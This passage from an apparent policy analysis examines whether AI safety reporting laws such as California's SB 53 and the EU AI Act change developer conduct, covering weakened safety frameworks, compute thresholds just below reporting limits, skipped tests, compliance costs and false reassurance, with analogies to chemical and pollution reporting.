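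Better evidence that reporting changes conduct would be companies doing something they weren't doing before. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with SB 53, is a small example. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that the framework commits Anthropic to almost exactly this and lists what changed in four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. However, Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them. Anthropic had also already been publishing marked-up revisions of its main voluntary policy, which show every change, without any law requiring it.

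Companies seem to have written more as the deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. The timing suggests that the laws helped. But the index also found that the frameworks were weak, with few numerical limits and little independent auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index's ranking.

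The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and its experts had to take companies' statements on trust. But Zhu reached a similar result by comparing successive versions of the frameworks line by line. Zhu traced 710 commitments and found that 75% of the changes to existing ones weakened or removed them. Companies' accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening. An AI model did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. Some of the revisions also predate the laws, so the study can't show that legal duties caused the weakening. Still, its findings show that fuller documents can contain weaker promises. SB 53 gives companies a reason to weaken theirs, because it penalises broken promises but leaves companies largely free to choose what to promise.

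Comparing companies doesn't settle the matter either. In mid-2026, the five American companies in the index all had published frameworks, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had none. But the American frameworks came before the American law, so this difference isn't clear evidence that the law had an effect. The French company Mistral had no published framework either, although it is based in the EU. It may have sent one to the AI Office, since it signed the EU's code of practice, but investors and customers can't react to an unpublished document.

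There is very little evidence of changes in testing and security, which would matter more than changes in documents. According to the index, none of the nine companies had run an experiment on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people do something harmful, and almost none had a fully independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said they had finished only after staff had used the model broadly for a period. The Future of Life Institute could not grade spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe that protection, but a description doesn't show whether it has improved.

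Reporting on outside audits was poor when SB 53 took effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public accounts of audits varied widely between companies and often gave little detail about methods, and it cited analyses suggesting that the quality of these accounts had declined. More detailed accounts in the future would be a reasonable sign that the law is working.

The European rules have had little visible effect on smaller developers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found few references to the AI Act on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Most of those references were about who was responsible for complying, not how anyone had complied. This is weak evidence about compliance, because a developer can obey the Act without mentioning it, but it gives no reason to think the Act has changed how these developers work.

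### Training runs just below the threshold

Reporting could also change conduct for the worse. A developer might make a training run slightly smaller to avoid having to report it, much as a factory might keep its use of a chemical just under the 10,000-pound reporting threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that such evasion would itself reduce risk, because less training compute generally means a less capable and less dangerous model.

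That depends on how much compute the developer has to cut. Going from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 is a cut of about 6%. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, as in the estimate used earlier, they make up for that cut in about three weeks. Making up for a cut from 5 × 10^26 to the same size would take 21 months. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore holds for the largest runs but not for those just over the threshold.

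Outsiders would have trouble detecting the smaller cut in training compute, because Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are typically off by a factor of two. Lawmakers could ask for a one-line notice of any run above half the threshold, which would let officials see whether many runs stop just short of it. Developers also have little reason to stay below the threshold if exceeding it only means filing a short form, but they have more reason if it means yearly audits, as in Illinois.

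### Tests that nobody runs

Heim and Koessler expect companies to test more so that they have something to report, but a company could also test less to avoid finding problems it would have to disclose. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of a worrying result, which would lead to a delay costing $20 million. The expected cost of testing is then $3 million. Unless the company values what it would learn, it will test only if leaving the answer blank in its report would cost it more than that in lost goodwill. It may lose none if an overworked official doesn't notice the blank.

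American chemicals law is a discouraging precedent. For decades, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA and send any safety test results it had, but didn't have to run any tests. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. Companies evidently weren't much embarrassed to submit no data, perhaps because most others didn't submit any either.

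Frontier developers have stronger reasons to test, since their customers want reliable models and several of them built testing teams before any law required them to report results. The risk that they skip a test is greatest when it is expensive and could only produce bad news. The direct remedy is to require the tests, as the EU does for models with systemic risk. Asking every company the same specific questions would also help, because a missing answer stands out more when competitors have given theirs.

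### Moving the work abroad

It would make no sense for a company to move its training to a country without reporting requirements just to avoid filing a simple notice. The paperwork under the BIS proposal would have cost roughly $66,000 a year, or 0.05% of the cost of one run of 10^26 operations. Moving also wouldn't exempt a company from the European rules, which apply to anyone who sells in Europe.

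However, work can shift to another jurisdiction even if no company relocates. Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied penalties for water pollution in the United States. When one factory was penalized, others under the same regulator behaved better, but factories in the same industry under a different regulator behaved worse. They suggest this is because of competition, since if regulation makes one factory's products more expensive, its rivals elsewhere may produce more and pollute more.

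Penalties are a much heavier burden than forms, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of a duty to give notice. It is more relevant to the compulsory waiting periods in the newer proposals. If American companies have to hold back their best models for 90 days, some of their customers may turn to a foreign developer that tests less.

### Time taken from safety work

Reports take up the time of people who might otherwise be making models safer. BIS estimates that its survey would take 330 hours a year, which is about 0.8% of the working time of a 20-person testing team. If five governments each wanted a different report that took as long, the share would be about 4%, which is tolerable but wasteful. Detailed risk assessments would take much longer than the survey.

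The costs of the Toxics Release Inventory give a rough idea of what a permanent reporting system might cost. Logomasini (2010), in *Toxics Release Inventory*, cites estimates of up to nearly $1 billion a year. The publisher, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, campaigns against regulation, so the figure is probably near the top of the range. It comes to about $48,000 for each of the 21,000 sites, which is a real burden for a factory with ten employees but not for a company that can afford a frontier training run. Governments could still save developers a lot of unnecessary work by agreeing on one form.

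### False reassurance

Officials may also relax when the reports look good. The EPA announced its 2023 figures in a press release titled *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). Yet the agency's *Trends in Releases* lists how much factories produce and what raw materials they use among the many things that affect the totals. The largest part of the 21% fall between 2013 and 2022 came from metal mines disposing of less waste on land. Someone who read only the headline might think that factories in general had become much safer to live near.

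AI developers' documents can reassure people even when they contain no figures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that under SB 53 the public learns what companies intend to do, whereas controlling catastrophic risk requires proof that they have done it. ARI raises much the same objection to using the law as a model for federal legislation.

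Misplaced trust could be costly in the earlier example of an official deciding whether to order tests. After reassuring results from the developer, the chance that a model was dangerous was about 0.2%. If a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, skipping a $10 million test leaves an expected loss of about $22 million. Without the developer's results, the official would have tested every model, so a favourable report makes the public worse off in this case.

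Supporters of SB 53 can fairly reply that officials who receive no reports may be just as complacent and may not test anything. Ziosi and others describe the law as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they do and public bodies check it. But they add that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Until it has one, officials would do better to treat a reassuring report as a list of claims to test.
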